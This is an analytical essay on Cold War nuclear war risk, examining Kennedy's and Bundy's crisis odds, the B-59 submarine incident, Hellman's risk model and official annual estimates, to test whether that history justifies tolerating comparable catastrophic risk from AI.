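# Cold War nuclear war risk as evidence of what societies will tolerate, and what it implies for AI

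## The argument from Cold War nuclear risk, and the terms it needs

For more than four decades after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons to deter the other from attacking. Deterrence could have failed, and estimates of how likely that was differ widely, but people went on working, voting and raising children. This history now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI researchers think advanced systems could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war or worse, and people disagree about how much of that risk is too much. The Cold War can be read as evidence of how large a catastrophic risk a society will tolerate. The precedent argument builds on that reading. It holds that because societies lived with Cold War nuclear risk, an AI risk of similar size is within what they tolerate.

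### How deterrence worked and how it could fail

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In *Framing the Questions*, a chapter on how to assess the risk of nuclear war, Scouras describes how the United States sought to contain Soviet expansion by threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear devastation if Soviet forces attacked America or its allies. Such a threat works only if the victim of a surprise attack still has weapons to fire afterwards. Planners therefore judged their forces against the hardest case they could imagine, a massive strike without warning on their weapons and command system. Both superpowers spread their warheads over land-based missiles, submarines and long-range bombers. An attacker could not count on destroying all three at once, so retaliation was close to certain and a first strike gained nothing. Neither side had to fire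 early for fear of losing its forces.

This reasoning applies to a leader who considers an attack and decides against it, but much less to a launch caused by an accident, a misread signal or a junior commander's panic. Scouras argues that the recorded close calls and false alarms were more likely to have led to nuclear use than any deliberate calculation was. In his view, the most serious near miss (an incident that could have led to nuclear use but did not) may have been during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American ships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear-armed torpedo. Another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The story became public only in 2002.

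Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system was wrong. They think a Soviet counterstrike would have been likely if he had passed the warning on, though that is a guess about what his superiors would have done.

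A risk of war remained even while deterrence worked, and governments knew it. Scouras attributes the arms control agreements, from the hotline between Washington and Moscow to the New START treaty, mainly to fear of nuclear war.

### From a yearly chance to a chance over decades

A probability of war means little without a time period. The annual probability is the chance of war in a given year. The cumulative probability is the chance of at least one war over a stated number of years, and over a long period it can be far larger than the annual probability.

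Suppose the annual probability is *p* and stays the same. The chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. Whatever remains is the cumulative probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of avoiding it for 45 years, roughly the length of the Cold War, would be 0.99^45, or about 64 per cent. The cumulative probability of war would be about 36 per cent over that period and 55 per cent over 80 years, roughly the time since 1945. Over such periods, small differences in the yearly risk greatly change the cumulative probability.

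| Annual probability | Over 10 years | Over 45 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 36% | 55% |
| 2% | 18% | 60% | 80% |

The formula assumes a constant risk, which no historian of the period would accept. If the risk changes from year to year, the cumulative probability is one minus the product of the yearly chances of survival. Scouras points out that under a constant risk, however small, the probability of eventual nuclear use approaches 100 per cent over time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, go further and call it a "statistical near-certainty" that deterrence will fail in the long run. That follows if the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, but if the risk keeps falling fast enough, the cumulative probability levels off below 100 per cent.

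Crisis odds are the chance that one particular crisis ends in war. President Kennedy reportedly put them at "somewhere between one out of three and even" for the Cuban missile crisis. Turning crisis odds into an annual probability also requires knowing how often such crises happen. If a crisis with a one-in-five chance of war happened about once in twenty years, such crises would add about 1 percentage point to the annual probability (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01). Someone who quotes "one in five" and someone who quotes "1 per cent a year" may therefore hold the same view of the danger. The distinction also matters for judging what people will tolerate, because a crisis that lasts two weeks is too short for people to get used to living with its odds.

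### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

Safety regulators distinguish "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk, though the two words are near synonyms in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), published by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The Executive first issued the document in 1988 after Sir Frank Layfield, who had reported on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that it publish guidelines on the subject. The document covers only reactors, but its terms also fit nuclear weapons.

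In the Executive's sense, people tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. They do not regard it as negligible, and they keep it under review and reduce it further when they can. Accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". The Executive's tests for industrial hazards follow the same lines. A regulator refuses some risks outright, because they are too large or their outcome is too terrible, and leaves others alone because they are already so small that no further precaution is necessary. Risks in between must come down as far as is reasonably practicable, given the benefits and the cost of further reduction.

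A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which action must follow. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) uses the term this way, but it defines risk tolerance more loosely than the Executive does, as the amount of risk that a society or individual will withstand. The difference is easy to miss, and it matters to the precedent argument because a society can withstand a risk that it knows little about or believes nobody controls, but cannot tolerate such a risk in the Executive's sense. Cold War governments kept negotiating to reduce the danger of nuclear war, so by the Executive's standard they did not accept the risk. It is harder to say whether their citizens tolerated it.

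Two further points in the Executive's document are relevant to the comparison with AI. People demand much lower levels of risk when others impose it on them than when they choose it themselves. The Executive also assigns the final judgement on whether a risk is tolerable to the people who bear it, acting through public discussion and representative institutions, rather than to experts alone.

Comparisons of risk also need to distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Among its examples, the Executive lists a 1 in 100 yearly risk of death for someone who spends five hours every weekend climbing rocks alone. That is an individual risk, the yearly chance that one person dies. A 1 per cent annual probability of nuclear war is the same number, but it is a societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills a great many people at once. Each person's own yearly risk of dying in the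 war would be below 1 per cent, because some people would survive it. But a nuclear war could also destroy whole countries, which a million separate climbing deaths would not do.

### The argument in premises

Regulators can look up a limit for many industrial hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that legislatures, civil society and rule-making bodies had yet to agree on one for AI. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still discuss international restrictions on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as proposals, with open questions about whether anyone could verify them. Without a limit, people look for a similarly grave danger that the world has already lived with, and nuclear war is the obvious candidate. In 2023, many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics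 and nuclear war.

Set out in full, the precedent argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The risk of nuclear war during the Cold War was large.
2. The societies that ran this risk knew of it and tolerated it.
3. What a society has tolerated shows its standard for risks of that kind.
4. Advanced AI is like nuclear weapons in the respects that matter to the standard.
5. Therefore an AI risk of the same size is tolerable.

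Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and it must specify whether the risk is annual or cumulative. If the risk of nuclear war was 1 per cent a year, it was about 36 per cent over the 45 years of the Cold War. Someone who believes that building superintelligence carries a one-off 10 per cent chance of disaster could then call that ten times the Cold War level or less than a third of it, depending on which figure they used.

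Premise 2 conflates knowledge and consent. Citizens who learned of the submarine incident forty years later could not have taken it into account at the time. If "tolerated" has the Executive's meaning, the premise also requires that people had confidence in the controls.

Premise 3 relies on revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they do rather than what they say. The method works well for shoppers, who could have bought something else. Anyone applying it to the Cold War also has to explain why the same society held very different standards of risk at the same time. Khlaaf and Myers West recall that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found modern risk analysis, recommended an upper bound for civil nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. His figure is an individual risk, so it can't be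 compared directly with the probability of a war. Still, standards for civil nuclear power are also evidence of what risk Americans of that era would tolerate, and the precedent argument is based only on the weapons.

Premise 4 depends heavily on whether the nuclear risk was forced or chosen. A risk is forced when people run it because a rival's threat makes every alternative look worse. It is chosen when people run it for a benefit and declining would leave them no worse off than before. Defenders of deterrence regarded nuclear risk as forced. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, treats AI risk as chosen. It argues that there is no looming threat against which superintelligence is the only hope, and concludes that the limit for AI should be considerably stricter than the one engineers apply to the risk of a skyscraper collapsing. The comparison may also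 fail because the harms differ in kind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* likens AI to nuclear winter, whose effects cascade slowly and uncertainly through global systems, and warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear exchange invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous.

The argument also needs a step from "tolerated", which describes what people did, to "tolerable", which is a judgement about it. A society can put up with a risk that it should have refused. Even granting all four premises doesn't justify leaving the risk as it is, because a risk that is tolerable in the Executive's sense still has to be reduced wherever that is reasonably practicable.

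### Who makes the comparison, and why

Most writers who compare AI with Cold War nuclear risk want to frighten their readers, or at least make them more cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Kennedy's odds under the heading "Actors May Risk Extinction Over Individual Defeat". Neither superpower wanted to be in such danger, they write, but each saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival and kept building. They then imagine military leaders who believe that an AI project carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that abstaining carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Such leaders might well accept the 10 per cent risk. The numbers are illustrative, and the logic does not depend on them. Each side's choice is rational on its own, but together the choices could end in extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals have to cooperate.

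In a later passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang make a similar point. They recall the slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues use the passage as a reason against racing. Both works use the Cold War to predict how frightened governments behave, and a reader can accept that prediction while thinking the behaviour indefensible.

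*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which calls for an international obligation to regulate AI, argues that people take the prospect of a nuclear exchange very seriously even though they assume the risk is not extremely high. If AI is comparably dangerous, the paper reasons, its development warrants the same caution. Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies and some AI safety organisations invoking an arms race at all. They argue that the Cold War produced strict methods for deciding how safe a technology has to be, and that talk of a race with China is now an excuse to drop them.

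It is hard to find an author who says outright that the Cold War entitles anyone to run a similar risk with AI. The permissive version is more often implied, as when someone answers a warning about AI by remarking that the world has lived with the bomb since 1945. The remark sounds reassuring because there has been no nuclear war in that time. Rendall and colleagues see this as the problem, because they think decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will succeed forever. They fear that early success in controlling AI would breed the same complacency. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) supplies material for both sides. It credits nuclear weapons with saving many millions of lives, a benefit that could justify tolerating a risk. It also says that the long peace has made many people forget the danger, and if so, those people are not tolerating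 the risk in the regulator's sense.

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, another LessWrong post, argues that anyone who thinks it was all right to test the first atomic bomb while there was still some doubt about whether it would set fire to the atmosphere will also find the next gamble reasonable, and the one after that, until the cumulative probability of extinction approaches certainty. The post allows two exceptions. AI might lower other extinction risks by more than it adds, or the alternative might be worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by a totalitarian state that built the technology first. A commenter replies that if a successful AI project made the world lastingly safe, it would be the last such gamble, and whether to take it would depend on what would happen otherwise.

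## What Kennedy's odds in the Cuban missile crisis measured

The first premise of the precedent argument, that the risk of nuclear war was large, needs a figure. President Kennedy's odds are an obvious candidate, because he had to decide what to do. They refer to thirteen days in October 1962. On 16 October Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", and threatened further military action if it failed. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and private agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

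### One sentence in Sorensen's book

The odds come from *Kennedy* (1965), by Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel, and Scouras quotes the sentence in a note. Sorensen wrote that the odds that the Soviets "would go all the way to war" had seemed to Kennedy "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy gave these odds after the crisis, describing what he had believed during it, and Sorensen does not say when the conversation took place. The book appeared two years after Kennedy's assassination, so he could not correct or explain the figure.

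As Scouras points out, the sentence refers to war without specifying nuclear war. He thinks the distinction makes little difference, because a conventional war that the Soviets started, perhaps over Berlin, would probably have become nuclear. That is reasonable, but to get the chance of a nuclear war that began this way, we have to multiply Kennedy's odds by the chance that such a war would turn nuclear. If that chance was one in two, the result is one in six to one in four. Taken literally, the sentence also covers only what the Soviets would do and leaves out a war that began with an American attack or an accident, so the total risk Kennedy saw could have been higher.

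Later writers have blurred these details. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a handout for his Stanford students, treats the odds as evidence about the chance of crossing the nuclear threshold, though he concedes in a footnote that Kennedy's words do not mention nuclear weapons. The Harvard Gazette's *JFK and the Cuban missile crisis* (2007), a report on a public forum where Sorensen himself was the guest, attributes the same odds to historians judging "in hindsight". A reader would mistake Kennedy's recollection of how he had felt for a finding that scholars had reached by weighing the evidence.

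### Bundy's one in a hundred

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, sat through the same meetings but gave much lower odds. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), his history of decisions about the bomb, he put the chance of nuclear war in the crisis at up to 1 in 100. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, Bundy thought the risk was greater than at any time before or since, but still fairly small, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would mean.

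Other insiders were just as divided. Hellman quotes Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, who feared at the height of the crisis that he might not live to see another Saturday night. He also quotes Douglas Dillon, another adviser, who recalled in 1987 that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in a 2017 memoir that the risk on 27 October was far greater than 1 in 100, and greater than defence official Paul Nitze's estimate of 1 in 10. Milan reprints the passage in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

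Kennedy's odds are 33 to 50 times Bundy's upper figure. Part of the gap arises because Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war, but this difference cannot explain all of it. For both to be right, a war that the Soviets started would have had only a 2 or 3 per cent chance of turning nuclear, whereas Scouras expects a high likelihood. Even if the chance was one half, Kennedy's odds imply a risk of nuclear war 17 to 25 times Bundy's upper figure.

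Kennedy was also recalling a belief he had held before he knew how the crisis would end, while Bundy was writing after 26 years without a nuclear war. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) draws on the psychologist James Blight, who argues that people who look back on the crisis lose touch with the fear of not knowing what would happen next. Hindsight may therefore have lowered Bundy's estimate. But memory can also exaggerate a danger, especially for a leader whose reputation depends on having escaped it.

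Bundy's reason for optimism also covers only some of the ways a war could have started. If both leaders dreaded nuclear war, neither was likely to order one, but their dread protected less against a mistake by a pilot, radar operator or submarine captain. Hellman discounts Bundy's and Dillon's views for this reason and uses 10 to 50 per cent as the chance that such a crisis goes nuclear.

The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence for Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's. Peace had at least a 99 per cent chance if Bundy was right and a 50 to 67 per cent chance if Kennedy was, so the outcome favours Bundy's estimate by a factor of two at most, while their estimates of the risk of war differ by a factor of 33 or more. Scouras adds that personal estimates of nuclear risk tend to cluster at either 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and he suspects that human intuition cannot make much finer distinctions.

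### The submarine that neither man knew about

On 27 October American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. In the usual account, Vasili Arkhipov stopped the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, from using a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, traces this account to a 1995 Russian newspaper article based on interviews with Vadim Orlov, who had led the submarine's radio intercept unit. The story became widely known only after a 2002 conference in Havana.

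In Orlov's version, Savitsky, the captain, gave the order while the submarine was still under water. The crew had endured great heat and repeated explosions, and he thought war might already have begun. The explosions were practice depth charges, which the Americans dropped to signal the submarine to surface. Washington had sent an explanation of the signals to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it. The National Security Archive (2012) also reports that the captains had oral instructions to use their nuclear torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull.

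Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, told the story differently in 2012. He said B-59 had already surfaced when low-flying aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

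Arkhipov, who is credited with preventing the launch, gave his only known public account of the incident in Moscow in 1997. He described the aircraft, the searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire, and said that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct and assumed that he was at war. He did not say that Savitsky had ordered a nuclear launch, and he left out his own part. The Archive interprets the speech as implicit confirmation of the story. It also interprets the story's omission from the commanders' report of December 1962 as concealment, though the omission fits equally well with an incident that was less serious than Orlov remembered. Two other officers from B-59 later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but neither had witnessed the exchange on the tower. The Archive has called Orlov's depiction of the order "controversial".

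In all the accounts, a frightened captain with a nuclear torpedo came close to mistaking harassment for war. They don't establish whether he gave a real order, or how many steps then remained before a launch. Firing the torpedo would have been an act of nuclear war at sea, but would not necessarily have led to an all-out exchange. Scouras notes that neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew of the episode when he made his estimate. He thinks it unclear whether knowing about it would have changed their estimates, since both could have imagined such accidents.

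There were other near misses during the crisis. Katzenstein summarises archival research by Scott Sagan, who found that on 25 October a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm. The wrong bell rang at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway believing that war had begun. On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida, because someone had loaded a test tape as a satellite came over the horizon.

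### The choices open to Kennedy

Kennedy could have left the missiles where they were. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, he, McNamara and Bundy agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat to the United States. But Kennedy had publicly warned in September against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, and McNamara saw their arrival mainly as a domestic political threat to the administration. Inaction also risked a later war. Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, writes that Khrushchev had hoped to negotiate from strength over Berlin and other disputes.

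The military chiefs wanted an air strike, and several wanted an invasion to follow. McNamara's introduction to Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days: A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) explains that an attack would have killed thousands of Cuban civilians and American troops. It might also have led Soviet crews in Cuba to launch nuclear weapons, or the Soviet government to retaliate against Berlin and other exposed points of the Western alliance. The blockade, which McNamara called "far less risky", gave Khrushchev time to back down. But it left the existing missiles in place while work on the sites continued, and it could have led to a clash with a Soviet ship.

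Senator William Fulbright ranked the options differently. Hellman quotes him telling Kennedy that an invasion was safer than a blockade because it involved only the United States and Cuba, whereas stopping a Russian ship meant confronting Russia. Fulbright overlooked the Soviet troops already on the island. Katzenstein reports that American planners put their number at 10,000 when there were about 40,000. Senator Richard Russell also wanted an invasion, and said that the country would have to take the gamble of nuclear war at some point.

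Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range battlefield nuclear weapons. At a conference in 1992, McNamara said there was a 99 per cent probability that a US invasion would have started a nuclear war. He had just heard a claim that the local Soviet commander had the authority to use these weapons. Coleman explains that historians later corrected this claim, because Soviet commanders had the technical means to use the weapons but were under orders not to without explicit permission from Moscow. McNamara's figure is therefore too high, but it shows that the odds of war depended heavily on which option Kennedy chose.

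Sorensen's sentence gives a single range and no odds for the alternatives, so we can infer little from it about what Kennedy was willing to tolerate. Suppose he thought the blockade carried a one-in-three chance of war and an invasion a one-in-two chance. Choosing the blockade would show that he preferred the smaller danger, but not that he found one in three tolerable in the regulators' sense, which requires confidence in the controls. Hellman mentions that Kennedy had the families of White House staff leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggests he had little such confidence.

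If Kennedy thought that leaving the missiles alone carried a lower chance of war, then he took on extra risk to protect his credibility, his alliances and his position at home. That could support the opposite reading, that he tolerated a risk for a benefit. Whether he did depends on how likely he thought a later war over Berlin would have been if he had done nothing, and his one recorded figure does not cover that. He was also willing to make a concession to end the danger. According to the Harvard Gazette, Sorensen recalled Kennedy saying that history would regard the proposal to trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba as a rather reasonable offer. Keeping that concession secret protected America's standing with its allies, but it also kept the public from seeing everything the United States had given up in the settlement.

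Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, thought the decision left the moral question open. An editor's note to a newspaper serialisation of his manuscript says he planned to add a discussion of what could give any government the moral right to put its own people, and possibly all people, in such danger. He was assassinated in 1968 before he could write it.

### Spreading one crisis over 38 years

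Comparing Kennedy's crisis odds with an annual probability requires a choice of period. One reasonable choice is the 38 years from 1953, the year of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, to 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. Suppose that the missile crisis was the only occasion in those years when war could have begun. The yearly average is then the constant annual probability *p* that gives the same cumulative probability over the whole period. For odds of one in three:

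1 − (1 − *p*)^38 = 1/3, so *p* = 1 − (2/3)^(1/38) ≈ 1.1%

Even odds give 1 − (1/2)^(1/38), or about 1.8 per cent. Simply dividing the odds by 38 gives somewhat lower figures, 0.9 to 1.3 per cent, because a constant yearly risk adds up to more than the cumulative probability it produces. The result changes a good deal with the starting odds and the period:

| Odds for the crisis | Yearly average over 38 years | Yearly average over 80 years |
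|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (Bundy's upper figure, nuclear war) | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 6 (Kennedy's lower figure, if half of wars turn nuclear) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 4 (Kennedy's higher figure, if half of wars turn nuclear) | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 3 (Kennedy's lower figure, any war) | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2 (Kennedy's higher figure, any war) | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The danger was far more concentrated than the average suggests. On Kennedy's odds, the risk was about 3 to 5 per cent a day during the thirteen days of the crisis. Spread over 38 years, the same risk comes to between 0.003 and 0.005 per cent a day, roughly a thousand times less. But people in 1955 or 1975 bore none of the crisis's risk. If Americans put up with an ordinary year in the 1970s, that isn't evidence of whether they would have put up with the danger of October 1962 permanently.

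The calculation also sets the risk in every other year to zero, which leaves out the false alarm of 1983 and the crises over Berlin. If Kennedy's odds were right, the true average must be higher. But a single crisis is weak evidence of how often such crises occur. If they happened once a century on average, there would be a 26 per cent chance of seeing exactly one in 38 years. If they happened once a decade, the chance would be 8.5 per cent. Those chances are too high to rule out either rate, even though the rates differ by a factor of ten.

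Averaging also treats all wars as equally bad, though one in 1985 could have been far more destructive than one in 1955. By Katzenstein's figures, the Soviet Union had about 200 nuclear weapons in 1955 and roughly five times as many by 1960, and the two superpowers together had about 70,000 in the 1980s.

### What changed afterwards

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline made it easier for the leaders to correct a misunderstanding between them, but it could not have helped a submarine captain who was out of contact with his headquarters. In August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis probably helped bring about the treaty, but the idea was older. Robert Kennedy recalled the Soviet ambassador telling him, some weeks before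 the crisis, that Moscow was ready to sign an atmospheric test ban if the two sides could reach certain agreements on underground tests.

Neither agreement limited the number of weapons. Katzenstein puts the American arsenal at about 20,000 warheads in 1960 and 31,000 in 1967. The two governments worked to make a crisis less likely to run out of control while their arsenals kept growing. They reduced only the risks they could reduce without giving up nuclear deterrence.

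Kennedy did knowingly leave one nuclear danger in place. On 17 November 1962, nearly three weeks after Khrushchev backed down, the director of the CIA told him that hundreds of short-range Soviet missiles were still in Cuba. Coleman's study of the settlement shows that some could carry nuclear warheads. They could hit the naval base at Guantánamo Bay and ships near the coast, though not American cities, and an invading army might have faced nuclear attack. An invasion was still an option, and preparations for one had peaked only two days earlier.

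Several of Kennedy's advisers later said they had known nothing of battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba during the crisis. McNamara said "we never in the world believed" that Khrushchev had them there. Coleman disputes this. A White House recording shows that officials briefed Kennedy and his advisers on 26 October about launchers for the Luna, a battlefield rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead. They had no conclusive proof that warheads had arrived, but Coleman finds that they explicitly assumed it. He concludes that the weapons were a known risk for part of the crisis and became an "acceptable risk" in the settlement. Kennedy was more willing than some of his advisers and many critics in Congress to live with a permanent military danger in Cuba.

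Coleman's "acceptable" is closer to what the regulators call "tolerable." American intelligence kept watching the island well into 1963, and Kennedy still spoke of "unfinished business" there that February. Accepting the risk helped him protect the agreement that had taken the larger missiles out, which he could have wrecked by pressing for the removal of every weapon. He also had partial control over the danger, since the short-range weapons were most likely to be used if the United States invaded, and he could decide not to order an invasion. The episode is better evidence of what Kennedy would tolerate than his odds are, but the risk he tolerated was much smaller than a one-in-three chance of war.

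## Estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war

Kennedy's odds refer to a single crisis. The first premise of the precedent argument is about the whole Cold War, so it needs an estimate that includes the ordinary years. Several American agencies made such estimates at the time, and researchers have since built models and surveyed experts. Most of the central estimates lie between 0.1 and 3 per cent a year, but they give the probability of different events, and some rely on the same inputs.

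### What American officials estimated

*War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), by an author identified only by the initials ajj, lists public estimates from US government bodies and their contractors. The earliest is from 1953, when Jack Hirshleifer gave a figure of 10 per cent a year in a paper on insurance against war damage. Hirshleifer was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to ajj, his figure assumed conditions like those of an unusually dangerous year. By the early 1960s, the consensus at RAND was about 1 per cent a year.

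The list has two sets of estimates for 1970, both from Jack Greene's 1972 report for the Office of Civil Defense. Estimates from the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a median of 0.5 per cent a year and a mean of 1 per cent. The Office of Civil Defense's estimates had a median of 1 per cent and a mean of 2 per cent. In both cases the mean is twice the median, which suggests that a few people gave much higher answers than the rest. In a 1983 civil preparedness guide, the Federal Emergency Management Agency put the chance of nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 a year or less.

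ajj gives page references for these figures but not the reasoning behind them, and describes them all simply as estimates of "nuclear war". A single weapon fired at sea and an all-out exchange could both fit that description. The agencies also had interests of their own. Greene called his report *The case for civil defense*, and it is easier to justify spending on shelters if war is fairly likely. The Joint Chiefs commanded the forces that were supposed to prevent a war, so they may have leaned the other way.

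Official estimates fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent in thirty years. Part of this fall may reflect a real drop in risk, since by the 1970s both sides had forces that could survive a first strike. But FEMA produced the lowest estimate in 1983, the year of the false alarm that Petrov dismissed, and its staff could not have known about that incident. Their estimate shows what officials believed, but it may be a poor guide to how dangerous the year was.

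The range that ajj gives for the 1960s and 1970s, 0.5 to 2 per cent a year, includes Kennedy's lower odds spread over 38 years, a later calculation that no agency made at the time. Without it, estimates from RAND, the Joint Chiefs and the Office of Civil Defense still support the range, and they imply roughly a 5 to 18 per cent chance of nuclear war per decade. Officials who believed these estimates were living with a risk that they did not regard as remote.

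ajj collects several kinds of estimate for the years after the Cold War. James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former commander of NATO's forces, put the probability of nuclear war at about 1 per cent in an ordinary year and 10 per cent in 2017, when the United States and North Korea were threatening each other. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated the chance that every principal city in the United States, Russia and China would be destroyed simultaneously at 0.11 per cent a year, or once in 910 years.

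Another figure is ajj's deduction from a US Coast Guard risk assessment. The Coast Guard gave an attack by a state a risk score of 1,647. It gave a score of 34,220 to the smuggling of a weapon of mass destruction, which it thought had a 5 per cent annual probability. It placed both events in the same class of severity, so the ratio of the scores should equal the ratio of the probabilities. If the 5 per cent estimate is accurate, the annual probability of a state attack is 0.24 per cent (1,647 ÷ 34,220 × 5 per cent).

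### From an initiating event to a full-scale war

In 2008 Martin Hellman published what he believed to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He had searched the literature and consulted specialists in risk and national security, but found no study of how often deterrence could be expected to fail. Official estimates already existed, but evidently few people knew of them.

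Hellman used probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for systems such as nuclear reactors. It breaks a disaster that has never happened into a sequence of smaller failures, some of which have. To keep the work manageable he considered only one kind of disaster, a war that grows out of a crisis over Cuba. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* he explains the four steps:

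1. Something happens that could set off a major crisis over Cuba. Hellman counted three such events in 50 years, or 6 per cent a year. They were the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for a missile defence system in eastern Europe.
2. The event leads to a crisis. One of the three did, so the probability is one third, and the chance of a crisis is 2 per cent a year.
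3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis. Hellman gave this a probability of 10 to 50 per cent, which makes the chance of nuclear use 0.2 to 1 per cent a year.
4. The first use leads to a full-scale war. He again used 10 to 50 per cent, for a final result of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year.

As a single calculation:

0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

The first two steps use historical data, but the 2 per cent they produce depends only on the missile crisis of 1962. Hellman counted three initiating events in 50 years, one of which led to a crisis, and this amounts to one crisis in 50 years. If he had counted six initiating events, the rate in the first step would have doubled and the probability in the second would have halved, so the result would still have been 2 per cent. Hellman conceded that 1 or 4 per cent was also arguable. He later decided to merge the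 two steps, because fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, suggest that Hellman should have used ranges for the first two steps as well as the last two. They point out that with slightly different luck, there might have been either no such events in 50 years or six of them.

The third and fourth steps are matters of judgement, because no crisis between nuclear powers has led to nuclear use. For the third, Hellman relied on the recollections of Kennedy and his advisers but discounted the most optimistic, including Bundy's. Using Bundy's 1 per cent for the third step, with everything else unchanged, sharply lowers the chance of full-scale war, to between 0.002 and 0.01 per cent a year.

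Hellman describes his result as a lower bound because it leaves out wars that begin over Berlin, Georgia or a false alarm. Including them would raise the total, but the result is a lower bound only if the probabilities already in the chain are not too high, and nobody can check the last two of them.

By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument, which tests successive powers of ten as estimates of the annual risk. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), a submission to a study that Congress had ordered, he thinks 10 per cent a year is almost surely too high, because the world had gone sixty years without nuclear war, and 0.1 per cent is too low, because it would mean that current policies could go on for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1 per cent, which as an order of magnitude covers roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent.

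Hellman argued against the 0.1 per cent figure in more detail the following year, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. There had been one major crisis in 66 years, and at that rate there would be about fifteen in a thousand years. Given how dangerous the first one was, he writes, at least one of the fifteen would probably end in nuclear war.

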